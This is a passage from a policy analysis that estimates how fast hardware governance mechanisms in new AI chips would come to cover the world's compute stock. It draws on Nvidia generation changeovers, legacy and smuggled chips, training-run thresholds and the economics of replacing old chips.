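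In practice, p also changes from quarter to quarter. Venkat Somala and Josh You report in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If a rule applied only to Nvidia, a jump like that would lower p within months. Buyers who dislike the mechanism could lower p further by choosing chips without it.

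Extending the rule to more designers later raises the maximum share of compute it can cover, but the chips those designers sold in the meantime stay ungoverned, like the chips sold before the rule. Nvidia might ship governed chips first, with every other designer following two years later, a plausible gap for firms that had just finalized the features of a chip generation. Coverage would then be 56% when the others join and would reach 90% about 3.5 years after Nvidia's first shipment, compared with 2.4 years if all designers had started together.

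### A gradual changeover in production

Even a designer that complies fully doesn't switch all its output at once. According to Epoch AI's sales table, Blackwell made up about 41% of the compute Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024 and 95% three quarters later. During such a changeover, the designer's older chips keep adding to the legacy stock.

To see what this costs, think of r + δ as a turnover rate. Each year, buyers must add new compute equal to r times the stock for it to grow and δ times the stock to replace what owners retire. Coverage therefore moves toward the governed share of current sales, at a speed of

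(r + δ) × (governed share of current sales − coverage so far)

If the governed share of sales rises evenly from zero to 100% over T years, this adds a fixed delay to every later milestone. Writing a for r + δ, the delay is

ln[(e<sup>aT</sup> − 1) / (aT)] / a

In the fast case, a one-year changeover delays coverage by 6.5 months. Half coverage then takes 15 months instead of 9, and 90% takes just under 3 years. The delay is slightly more than half the length of the changeover because sales are larger in the changeover's second half, so the ungoverned chips still sold then outweigh the governed ones sold early. In the slow case, the same changeover adds about 6 months, which hardly matters against a wait of ten years.

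### Where the formula can mislead

The formula counts compute by peak speed, which real workloads don't reach. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared a theoretical model of Nvidia chips with 111 test runs of one language model, and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak computing speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. This wouldn't affect coverage if all generations fell short by the same proportion, but newer chips often improve in ways that peak speed doesn't measure. For example, Nvidia's B200 and B300 have the same rating in H100-equivalents, although a rack of B300s has about 50% more memory and 50% more speed in 4-bit arithmetic.

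*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by raw speed. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its peak compute grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, new chips could make up half of the world's capacity to run agents in about 5 months and 90% in 18. These shorter times apply only to running agents, not to rules aimed at training.

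A second assumption is that owners use every chip equally. Some delivered chips are still waiting for installation, and a chip's age probably affects what its owner does with it. If the leading AI developers buy new hardware first, governed chips will make up a larger share of frontier training than of world compute. Anyone trying to avoid the rule, however, would seek out legacy chips and use them for the work it forbids. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a worldwide figure could be much too high or too low for the part that regulators care about most.

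The assumption of steady exponential growth is the least safe. Epoch AI's table shows sales rising by 40%, 43%, 12% and 28% in the four quarters to September 2025, whereas steady growth of 2.5 times a year would mean 26% every quarter. Uneven growth shifts the dates by a few months, and may even help at first, because a new governed generation would probably bring a jump in sales.

A lasting slowdown in sales delays coverage much more, and nearly all of the added delay falls on the later milestones. Suppose the stock of compute has been growing by a factor of 2.6 a year when the first governed chip ships, and sales stay flat from then on. Buyers then add new compute equal to 96% of the original stock each year, and half coverage takes about 12 months instead of 9. For 90% coverage, the new chips have to add up to nine times the original stock, which takes 9.4 years instead of 2.4 if no chips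 are retired.

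## How quickly past chip generations took over

The best evidence on how fast a feature in new chips could spread is how fast earlier generations replaced one another. Epoch AI estimated each generation's share of the compute in Nvidia's data-centre chips up to the end of 2024. Adding up the central estimates in Epoch AI's later sales data extends the record to September 2025.

| Quarter | Basis | Volta | Ampere | Hopper | Blackwell |
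|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2020 | In service | 93% | 4% | – | – |
| Q2 2021 | In service | 50% | 49% | – | – |
| Q4 2022 | In service | 12% | 87% | – | – |
| Q1 2023 | In service | 11% | 86% | 3% | – |
| Q1 2024 | In service | 4% | 47% | 49% | – |
| Q4 2024 | In service | 2% | 21% | 77% | – |
| Q4 2024 | Sold since 2022 | – | 7% | 82% | 11% |
| Q1 2025 | Sold since 2022 | – | 5% | 66% | 29% |
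| Q2 2025 | Sold since 2022 | – | 4% | 54% | 42% |
| Q3 2025 | Sold since 2022 | – | 3% | 43% | 54% |
| Q4 2025 | Sold since 2022 | – | 2% | 34% | 64% |

Volta is the architecture before Ampere. The last row is rougher than the others because it uses the previous quarter's prices to convert Epoch AI's figures for spending on each chip into compute.

Ampere's and Hopper's shares each rose from a few percent to 49% in a year. Blackwell's share passed half around the end of August 2025, less than a year after its first shipments, even though Nvidia was still selling Hopper chips. Between October 2024 and September 2025, Nvidia sold Hopper chips equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, nearly a third of all the Hopper compute it had sold by then. If Blackwell had been the first governed generation, the legacy stock would have grown by more than 40% in the year after the mechanism was introduced.

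Rubin's first recorded sales were $20 billion, in the quarter to October 2026, which would have bought 1.2 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Blackwell's prices. The total stock of Nvidia compute was probably above 20 million H100-equivalents by then, so Rubin's share was around 5%, or closer to 10% if it offers twice Blackwell's compute per dollar. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* reports a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce that Blackwell would make up 71% of Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2026, partly because Rubin was late. Rubin's main effect on the stock will therefore come in 2027.

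### How Epoch AI made the two estimates

The older estimate starts from a list of known AI clusters. For each month, Epoch AI counted the chips of each type that entered operation and multiplied the count by an estimated price, which it assumed falls by 30% a year. Because the known clusters accounted for only about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Epoch AI scaled them up to match the total, assuming the missing 80% had the same mix of chips and allowing three months between sale and first use. It then converted the chips into compute using their 16-bit speed.

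The newer estimate, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses Nvidia's revenue instead of a list of clusters. It splits the AI computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter among chip models, based on the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by its price. It counts only chips sold since the start of 2022.

Both estimates cover the end of 2024, but they differ on Ampere. The older one puts roughly 0.8 million H100-equivalents of Ampere chips in service, while the newer one counts only 0.3 million sold since 2022. Sales before 2022 account for about 0.2 million of the difference. The rest probably comes from the older method, since new chips are slow to appear in lists of known clusters and a falling price makes each dollar of revenue count as more old chips. The newer estimate is the better guide to recent generations, but it slightly overstates their share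 because it leaves out everything Nvidia sold before 2022. Adding those chips back lowers Blackwell's share in September 2025 from 54% to 52%.

Epoch AI's estimates can be checked against Nvidia's own figures. Jensen Huang said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Huang's numbers would put Blackwell's share of Nvidia's compute in late October at about 62% instead of 56%, so it would have passed half somewhat earlier. Epoch AI's *Changelog* also records a bug that had overstated Nvidia's prices for 2024 and 2025 and therefore understated the number of chips.

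The older method is supposed to subtract chips that have failed, assuming an average life of five years, but the published figures for the oldest chips don't seem to reflect this. Pascal, the architecture before Volta, has the same total at the end of 2024 as in the third quarter of 2018, although most of those chips should have failed in between. If the table does count failed chips as working, new generations had a slightly larger share than it indicates. The newer data don't subtract retired chips, which has the same effect.

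### One year to reach half, four years to fall below it

According to Epoch AI's summary of its older estimate, a chip generation tends to fall below half of total compute around four years after its introduction. This describes the same changeovers as the statement that a new generation reaches half in a year. The four-year figure is longer because it includes the time before the next generation exists.

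Nvidia first shipped Ampere in June 2020 and its successor, Hopper, 28 months later, in October 2022. Ampere's share of compute then took another 15 to 17 months to fall below half, a little under four years after Ampere first shipped. Volta's share also took about four years to fall below half, roughly three of them before Ampere arrived. Hopper's took just under three years, because Blackwell came about two years after Hopper and sold faster.

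For governance, the relevant start date is the first shipment of governed chips. Later generations can keep the mechanism, so governed chips as a group don't lose share when new generations arrive. Suppose Rubin is Nvidia's last ungoverned generation and the mechanism arrives with Feynman in late 2028. If the changeover went like the last three, ungoverned chips would fall below half of Nvidia's stock around the end of 2029, about three years after Rubin's introduction and one year after the first governed chip.

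### Testing the four-year deployment figure

The estimate that Ansari credits to the CNAS authors allows four years after development for deployment to become "sufficiently widespread". The table provides a test of this estimate using Nvidia's past chip generations. It shows the share of Nvidia's compute that would have had a mechanism if every data-centre chip from a given generation onward had included one, with time counted from the first quarter in which that generation appears in the data.

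| First generation with the mechanism | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | Q2 2020 | 49% | 79% | 91% | 97% |
| Hopper | Q1 2023 | 49% | 87–90% | – | – |
| Blackwell | Q4 2024 | About 61% | – | – | – |

Blackwell's first-year figure, and the Hopper and Blackwell figures after the first column of results, combine the sales data with older chips from the earlier estimate. Hopper has a range because estimates of the number of Ampere chips differ.

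On this record, four years is too long if "sufficiently widespread" means half of Nvidia's compute, about a year too long if it means 90%, and about right if it means 97%. Four years could still be reasonable for the whole world, where some designers would adopt the mechanism late or never, or for a period of slower growth. For example, coverage would reach 90% in four years if nobody retired any chips and the stock grew about 1.8 times a year, compared with the 2.3 times that Epoch AI measured for Nvidia since 2019.

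The four-year figure in the CNAS paper can't have come from Epoch AI's analysis of generations, which appeared a year later. One possible parallel is the spread of new number formats, which let chips do AI arithmetic with fewer bits. Epoch AI found that these took three to four years to become widespread. But developers adopt a number format when it suits them. A governance mechanism that is active from the factory wouldn't have to wait for developers to adopt it, whereas one that needs new software or the owner's cooperation might.

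High coverage also didn't depend on old chips leaving service. In Epoch AI's figures, Volta chips total about 80,000 H100-equivalents both in the second quarter of 2020, when they were 93% of Nvidia's compute, and at the end of 2024, when they were 2%. Even if some of those chips had failed by then, nearly all of the fall in Volta's share came from growth in Nvidia's other compute. A developer who kept its Volta chips throughout would have had as much ungoverned compute when coverage was 97% as when it was 4%.

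### Nvidia's changeover and the world total

Nvidia sells about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so a complete change in its products would not affect the remaining third or so. The shares below come from Epoch AI's sales data up to September 2025, with Amazon's figures reduced to match a later disclosure by Amazon.

| Designer | Share of compute sold since 2022 | Share of sales in Q3 2025 | Main evidence |
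|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 67% | 64% | Reported revenue and chip prices |
| Google | 18% | 21% | Broadcom's revenue and estimated production costs |
| AMD | 6% | 5% | Partly disclosed revenue and chip prices |
| Amazon | 5% | 6% | A company disclosure and data-centre estimates |
| Huawei | 4% | 4% | Outside analysts' estimates |

The cumulative column favours Nvidia a little, because its data begin in 2022 and those for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024.

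In September 2025, Blackwell made up 54% of Nvidia's compute but only about 36% of the total for all five designers. Its share of that total rose to around 43% by the end of the year, when the total had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents. Blackwell made up about 60% of the compute sold in the third quarter of 2025, so its share of the total could rise above half only slowly. Rubin began to replace it within about a year.

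The effect also varies by owner. Epoch AI found that Google held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its own TPUs. A feature introduced only in Nvidia's Blackwell chips would have missed most of Google's compute.

Google can change generations at least as fast as Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia and AMD typically make old and new chips side by side for several quarters, while Google switches TPU production from one chip to the next with little overlap. The sixth-generation TPU, v6e, rose from about 6% of Google's TPU compute in September 2024, when only pilot volumes existed, to 59% by June 2025. Such a fast switch adds less to the legacy stock than Nvidia's long overlap between Hopper and Blackwell did.

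The other American designers, Google, AMD and Amazon, happened to release new chips at around the same time as Blackwell. Together with Blackwell, the chips they introduced from mid-2024 onward made up a little over half of all five designers' compute by September 2025. The world total can therefore turn over nearly as fast as Nvidia's if the designers release new chips at about the same time. They had no common deadline in 2024, and a government that set one would have to fit it around several release schedules.

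The estimates for the smaller designers are weak. In early 2026 Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI's split between TPU generations relies heavily on conversations with experts and analysts. Designers it doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft, probably add less than 10% to the world total.

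Errors of this size matter less for the total than for individual firms. Cutting Amazon's figures almost in half raised Nvidia's share by only two or three percentage points. But these errors matter a great deal when judging a single country. If the Commerce Department's number covered all of Huawei's production, China would have had far less compute that an American rule couldn't cover.

### The influence of the boom

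Hopper's rise coincided with the 2023 surge in chip sales, so its first year is weak evidence of how quickly a new generation would take over in a quieter market.

A rough calculation suggests that the surge in spending sped up the takeover, especially in its later stage. At the end of 2022, the stock of Nvidia chips older than Hopper came to about 0.56 million H100-equivalents. Buyers had spent just under $10 billion on Nvidia's AI chips that year, according to Epoch AI's data. If they had kept spending at that rate and bought only H100s at $25,000 each, Hopper would have matched the older stock after about a year and a half. It actually took about one year. At the same rate of spending, the new chips would have taken 13 years to reach 90% of the combined stock, but Hopper and Blackwell together reached that share in about two and a half.

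Ampere is a fairer guide to ordinary conditions because its takeover was mostly complete before the surge began. It reached 87% of Nvidia's compute in two and a half years. But Nvidia's total compute was growing fast then too, by a factor of about 2.6 in Ampere's first year. None of the three changeovers happened while the stock was growing slowly, so they don't provide evidence for the much longer takeover times the formula gives for a slow market.

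### Do sales shares match use?

Owners of Blackwell chips may still do much of their work on older chips. As one check, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts which chips researchers name in open AI research papers, using actual papers up to June and a projection for the rest of the year.

| Chips | Mentions in 2026 papers (projected) | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
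| A100 (Ampere) | 15,327 | +0.4% |
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 9,823 | +111% |
| B100, B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 902 | 4.5 times |

Six years after the A100's launch, papers still mention it more often than Hopper, and Hopper more often than Blackwell, which is the reverse of their order in the sales data. Blackwell already made up well over half of the compute Nvidia had sold since 2022, yet papers mention Hopper 11 times as often. Hopper's mentions doubled in 2026, although Nvidia's sales of Hopper compute had peaked in the third quarter of 2024.

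Citations here trail sales by a year or more, because publication takes time and universities keep their machines for years, although Air Street Press regards citations as a leading indicator of wider use. The count also treats a paper that used eight A100s the same as one that used thousands of Blackwells, and the largest AI companies publish little of their best work. The papers are therefore weak evidence about where most compute is. They are better evidence that older chips stay useful and that a mechanism found only in new hardware would reach academic research late.

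Air Street Press also counts chips in publicly known clusters. As of July 2026 it had found about 461,000 Hopper GPUs and 120,000 Blackwells in operation, with another 309,000 Blackwells being installed in Nvidia's combined CPU and GPU systems. It concludes that Hopper is "the live installed base". This conflicts with Epoch AI partly because Air Street Press counts chips instead of compute. Even on Huang's figures, Hoppers outnumbered Blackwells by 4 million to 3 million in October 2025, but a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast.

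The rest comes from what the list leaves out. It contains about 12% of the Hoppers that Huang said Nvidia had shipped but only 4% of the Blackwells. It is much more likely that companies have not disclosed where most of the missing Blackwells are than that all of them are in warehouses. Storing them all would have left more than $100 billion of hardware unused for about eight months while chips were scarce. Some must be waiting for power or buildings, however, so Blackwell's share of running compute is probably somewhat lower than its share of sales.

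## How much of the world's compute must be covered

How much compute a policy must cover depends on its aim. A government that wants to check whether a chip sold to Singapore is still there needs a working mechanism only in that chip. Stopping everyone in the world from training a model above some size requires one in nearly every existing AI chip. For stricter aims, a percentage is a poor way to state the requirement, because the danger comes from the absolute amount of ungoverned compute, however small its share.

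### Checking exported chips

Export checks need the least coverage. A government can make the mechanism a condition of each export licence, so that every newly exported chip has it from the first shipment. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China. A location check on all 136,000 chips, which made up less than 2% of the world's compute, would have helped to settle whether they did.

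Legacy chips weaken export checks less than one might expect, because smugglers want new hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells were roughly half of the chips smuggled to China in 2025, their first full year on sale. If Blackwell had been the first governed generation, checks would have applied to much of the smuggling almost at once, though some smugglers would presumably have switched to H100s.

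### Domestic reporting of large training runs

A reporting rule applies only to training runs above a threshold, so we first need to estimate how many chips such a run takes. An H100's peak 8-bit speed is about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If a training run achieves a third of that, one H100-equivalent performs about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in three months. Completing a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the revoked US order, in that time takes about 19,000 H100-equivalents. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which takes about 1,900. Developers who train in 16-bit arithmetic need roughly twice as many.

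Many organisations own 1,900 H100s, but few train frontier models, and O'Gara and colleagues argue that governments should concentrate on those few. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together, these five probably used less than half of the compute then in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A mechanism could therefore cover all the machines these five use and still cover less than half of the world's compute.

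It would probably also reach them early. Epoch AI estimates, based on assumptions about OpenAI's mix of GPUs, that Blackwell chips made up most of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, when they were about 43% of the world total.

Domestic regulators also have other sources of information. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing, and Ansari rates monitoring through these records as deployable now. The chip mechanism mainly serves as a check on what companies report, and it would be a weak one if a company were determined to cheat. If 95% of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents had a mechanism, the other 5% could still complete four secret runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations every three months. Fines and whistleblowers would have to deter such runs.

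### An agreement between two states

Rival governments can't rely on each other's fines and whistleblowers, so each will care how much ungoverned compute the other has. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will keep more than 100,000 H100-equivalents outside the system. That is about enough to repeat the largest known training run, Grok 4, in three months. Epoch AI estimates that run used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

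At the end of 2025, the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China had about 2 million, counting smuggled chips. To leave no more than about 100,000 H100-equivalents ungoverned in each country, the United States would have to govern 99.3% of its compute and China 95%. If an agreement instead set the same percentage for both, such as 95%, the United States would have seven times as much ungoverned compute as China.

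China's 95% would have to include chips designed by Huawei, which American rules don't cover, so China would need to add its own mechanisms or accept inspectors. Missing one site could defeat the agreement. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. On paper, that could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about three and a half months, though Huawei's less mature software would make it slower in practice.

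### A worldwide limit on training

For a worldwide limit, let K be the installed base and X the amount of ungoverned compute that the limit can tolerate. Then

Required coverage = 1 − X/K

The table applies this to a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, about the total sold by the end of 2025, with X set at the compute needed to complete one forbidden run in three months.

| Largest run allowed (operations) | X (H100-equivalents) | Required coverage |
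|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> (EU threshold) | 1,900 | 99.99% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> (revoked US threshold) | 19,000 | 99.9% |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (Grok 4) | 97,000 | 99.5% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 190,000 | 99% |

The percentage of compute that must be covered rises as the world adds more. When the stock reaches 200 million H100-equivalents, the 10<sup>26</sup> limit requires 99.99% coverage, even if every new chip has a mechanism and no legacy chip has moved.

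These figures are stricter than necessary, because they treat all ungoverned chips as though one developer could use them together. Large training runs need fast connections between chips, so a thousand owners with 100 chips each can't easily match one owner with 100,000. A government could apply X to the largest ungoverned cluster anyone could assemble, and tolerate a much larger total number of ungoverned chips. How long that would stay safe is uncertain. Ansari lists distributed training, in which developers split one run between separate sites, among the main threats to governing AI through compute.

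### What remains when coverage is high

In January 2026 Epoch AI put the total AI compute sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Suppose none of those chips ever gets a mechanism, every chip sold afterwards has one, and owners retire 10% of the remaining older compute each year. After five years, about 8.9 million H100-equivalents of the older compute (15 million × 0.9<sup>5</sup>) would still be in service.

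If the world's compute had meanwhile grown by a factor of 2.6 each year, the total would be about 1.8 billion H100-equivalents and coverage would be 99.5%. If it had only doubled each year, coverage would still be 98%. In both cases, the legacy stock would be 8.9 million H100-equivalents. That is eight times the capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI put at 1.1 million in July 2026. It could support about 90 three-month training runs on the scale of Grok 4 at once. If 10% of the legacy stock were retired each year, it would take 48 years to fall to the 97,000 H100-equivalents needed for one such run.

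Old chips matter less every year if the limit is meant to stop somebody from secretly overtaking the leading developers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine in June 2030 will need 2 million chips. Two million chips as fast as Nvidia's average 2026 chip would equal nearly 8 million H100-equivalents, and the chips of 2030 will be faster. A single new machine could then outperform all the surviving legacy chips combined.

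If the concern is a fixed capability, such as a model that can help design a biological weapon, legacy chips remain just as dangerous over time. They may become more dangerous, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved each year while the legacy stock shrank by 10%, the number of dangerous training runs the stock could support would grow 1.8-fold each year.

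### The cost of a year's delay

The example assumes that governed chips began shipping in January 2026, but they didn't. At 2.6-fold annual growth, each year of delay multiplies the legacy stock by 2.6.

| First governed chips ship | Legacy stock on that date (H100-equivalents) | Remaining five years later, at 10% retirement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 8.9 million |
| January 2027 | 39 million | 23 million |
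| January 2028 | 101 million | 60 million |
| January 2029 | 264 million | 156 million |
| January 2030 | 685 million | 405 million |

Retiring 10% of chips a year would take nine years to undo one year of delay. For mechanisms that need new silicon, only the last two rows of the table are realistic, because a requirement made in December 2026 would first reach buyers between late 2028 and 2030. The stock may grow more slowly than the table assumes. If it grew 1.2 times a year, a year's delay would add only 20%.

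O'Gara and colleagues conclude from the long lead time that research on these mechanisms "cannot be purely reactive". The arithmetic supports this conclusion, at least for aims that depend on an absolute limit. Starting late does much less harm to export checks, because chips that stay with trusted owners at home don't need to be covered.

Where the legacy chips go also matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so those exports would also more than double the ungoverned compute in China that a later agreement would have to deal with.

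### Who owns the legacy chips

Most legacy compute belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The rest, a little under a quarter or nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, belonged to smaller cloud companies, SpaceXAI and a large group of unidentified customers that *AI Chip Owners* labels "Other".

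If the 8.9 million H100-equivalents in the example were owned in the same proportions, the five large American companies would have 6.3 million. Governments could supervise those chips fairly easily, with or without a mechanism, because the companies are well known and their buildings are hard to hide. Epoch AI's list of large data centres includes 28 sites, built or due by July 2026, with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each and about 8.5 million in total. Inspectors could visit all 28 sites.

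It also helps that developers often don't own the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so a separate company has records of their use. But a developer could divide its work among several cloud companies so that none has a full record. Ansari calls this the main difficulty with requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are, and notes a proposal for each provider to track a customer's accumulated chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears the threshold.

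Scattered owners are the harder problem. They would have about 2.1 million H100-equivalents in the example, and many of them may be small enough to escape notice but large enough to matter, since an owner with 5,000 H100s can complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. Nvidia's chips are also more widely spread than the overall figures suggest. According to Epoch AI, its four or five largest customers provide only about half of its data-centre revenue. Google, by contrast, has kept nearly all of its TPUs for its own data centres. The scattered share will grow if large companies sell their old chips when they upgrade.

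### Chips outside any mandate

A mandate on American chip designers would not cover Huawei's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is an almost negligible share of new compute, but it is enough for nine simultaneous training runs on the scale of Grok 4.

Smuggled chips are a problem of similar size. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, about 3% of the world's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press reports allege were diverted, then discounts claims that may be wrong and scales up for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000.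 The 90% range is wide because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling comes to light; Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. One is direct acquisition by universities and research institutes, so smuggling doesn't always involve elaborate criminal networks. Once new chips have a governance mechanism that is hard to remove, smugglers can add to China's ungoverned compute only by finding legacy chips. Legacy chips already in China would remain ungoverned.

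Consumer GPUs, which Nvidia sells for gaming, are the least well measured. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have connected large numbers of these GPUs to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms, because they are cheaper than dedicated AI chips or fall outside export controls. Epoch AI's sales data cover only dedicated AI chips, so a coverage figure based on them could reach 100% even if no gaming GPU were governed. Gaming GPUs are badly suited to the largest training runs, which need fast connections between processors. They are a more serious gap for a limit as low as 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but extending the mandate to them would bring in millions of people who have nothing to do with AI development.

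### Whether the supply chain will disperse first

In Ansari's scenarios, chip production spreads to so many suppliers that governments lose the power to require governance mechanisms sometime between about 2032 and 2036. Developing and deploying the mechanisms would take about that long, so Ansari argues that research has to begin soon for them to be ready in time.

There is little sign so far of production spreading to other companies. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described nearly all leading AI chips as coming from TSMC. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but this spreads production across countries without adding another company. If anything, it gives more allied governments some authority over the same supplier.

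China is the most likely source of a rival supply chain. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, mainly because export controls keep its manufacturer, SMIC, from making transistors as small as TSMC's. High-bandwidth memory is currently the tighter constraint, and with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

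SemiAnalysis estimates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC and its partners could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI dies a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them. Output could rise quickly if Chinese companies solved the memory problem. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. This evidence makes a loss of leverage before 2030 look unlikely, but it gives little indication of the situation in 2032, Ansari's earliest date.

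Ansari's comparison is also somewhat too strict. Governments need leverage over manufacturers while governed chips are being designed and sold, and chips that already have a mechanism keep it if a rival supplier appears later. If compute kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and all designers complied, a decision in December 2026 would bring coverage to 90% between spring 2031 and spring 2033, around the pessimistic date and well before the optimistic one. A decision two years later would miss the pessimistic date by at least a year. Slower growth would push all of these dates back.

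The mandate could speed up dispersal. Ansari lists concerns about sovereignty among the threats to hardware governance, and a country that fears a foreign government could switch off its chips has a reason to buy chips that government can't switch off, even if they cost more and perform worse.

How much dispersal a policy can tolerate depends on its aim. A mandate on American designers alone already can't enforce a worldwide limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because Huawei makes enough compute each year to exceed it many times over. Such a limit needs China's participation now, however the supply chain changes by 2032. Domestic reporting would keep working as long as domestic developers keep buying governed chips. Export checks could work the longest, since a government can attach conditions to its own companies' chips for as long as foreign buyers want them.

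## When owners retire or replace old chips

Upgrading can mean buying more chips, replacing working ones, or scrapping failed ones. Buying more chips removes no legacy compute, and replacing or scrapping old ones removes less than one might expect.

Buying more chips pays when their expected earnings exceed their full cost, including purchase, electricity, space and maintenance. Switching off an old chip doesn't recover its purchase price, so an owner with spare power and space should keep it as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Replacing it with a new chip that does the same work pays only if the new chip's full cost per unit of compute is lower than the old chip's running cost per unit. If a chip fails after its warranty ends, the owner scraps it when a repair would cost more than the chip could still earn.

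### When a new chip is cheaper than an old one

Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, so running one H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $980 a year.

A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. *CEO-DC* (2025), a model of data-centre costs and emissions, gives the B200's launch price as $44,250. If a large buyer pays $40,000 and writes it off over four years, the chip costs $10,000 a year, or $4,000 per H100-equivalent. Electricity adds about $560 a year per H100-equivalent. Replacing an H100 with the same amount of B200 compute would save $420 a year in electricity but add $4,000 a year in hardware costs.

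The table shows the electricity price above which a B200 would be cheaper than the electricity for an older chip. It compares the older chips by their 16-bit speed.

| Old chip | Power per H100-equivalent, with overheads | Electricity per year at $0.08 | Electricity price at which replacement pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta) | 4.7 kW | $3,330 | $0.12 per kWh |
| A100 (Ampere) | 2.5 kW | $1,780 | $0.26 per kWh |
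| H100 (Hopper) | 1.4 kW | $980 | $0.76 per kWh |

Some AI companies generate their own power because the grid can't supply them soon enough. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the cost of on-site gas power at $0.14 to $0.21 per kilowatt-hour, depending on the size of the site. At those costs it would pay to replace a V100 but not an A100.

Owners who rent space in someone else's building also save that rent when they remove a chip. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the running cost of an H100, including space, at $0.40 an hour, or about $3,500 for a full year. That is much closer to the cost of a new chip, though the new chip needs space too.

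*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from real workloads. It compares the cost of generating text on a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s with the cost on newer chips. With a 70-billion-parameter model and American electricity prices, running the V100s cost $0.20 per million tokens (fragments of words), while buying and running a B200 system cost $0.18, with the purchase price spread over three years. At Chinese electricity prices, the V100s cost $0.07 and the B200 system $0.17. With a much smaller model, running the V100s cost less than buying and running a B200 in every country tested, although the B200 used less electricity. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017, so it is only now becoming worth replacing, and only for some kinds of work in some places.

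### When power is limited

The result can reverse if the owner can't get more electricity. Each old chip then uses power that could run a more efficient chip, so keeping it also costs the owner what the more efficient chip would have earned.

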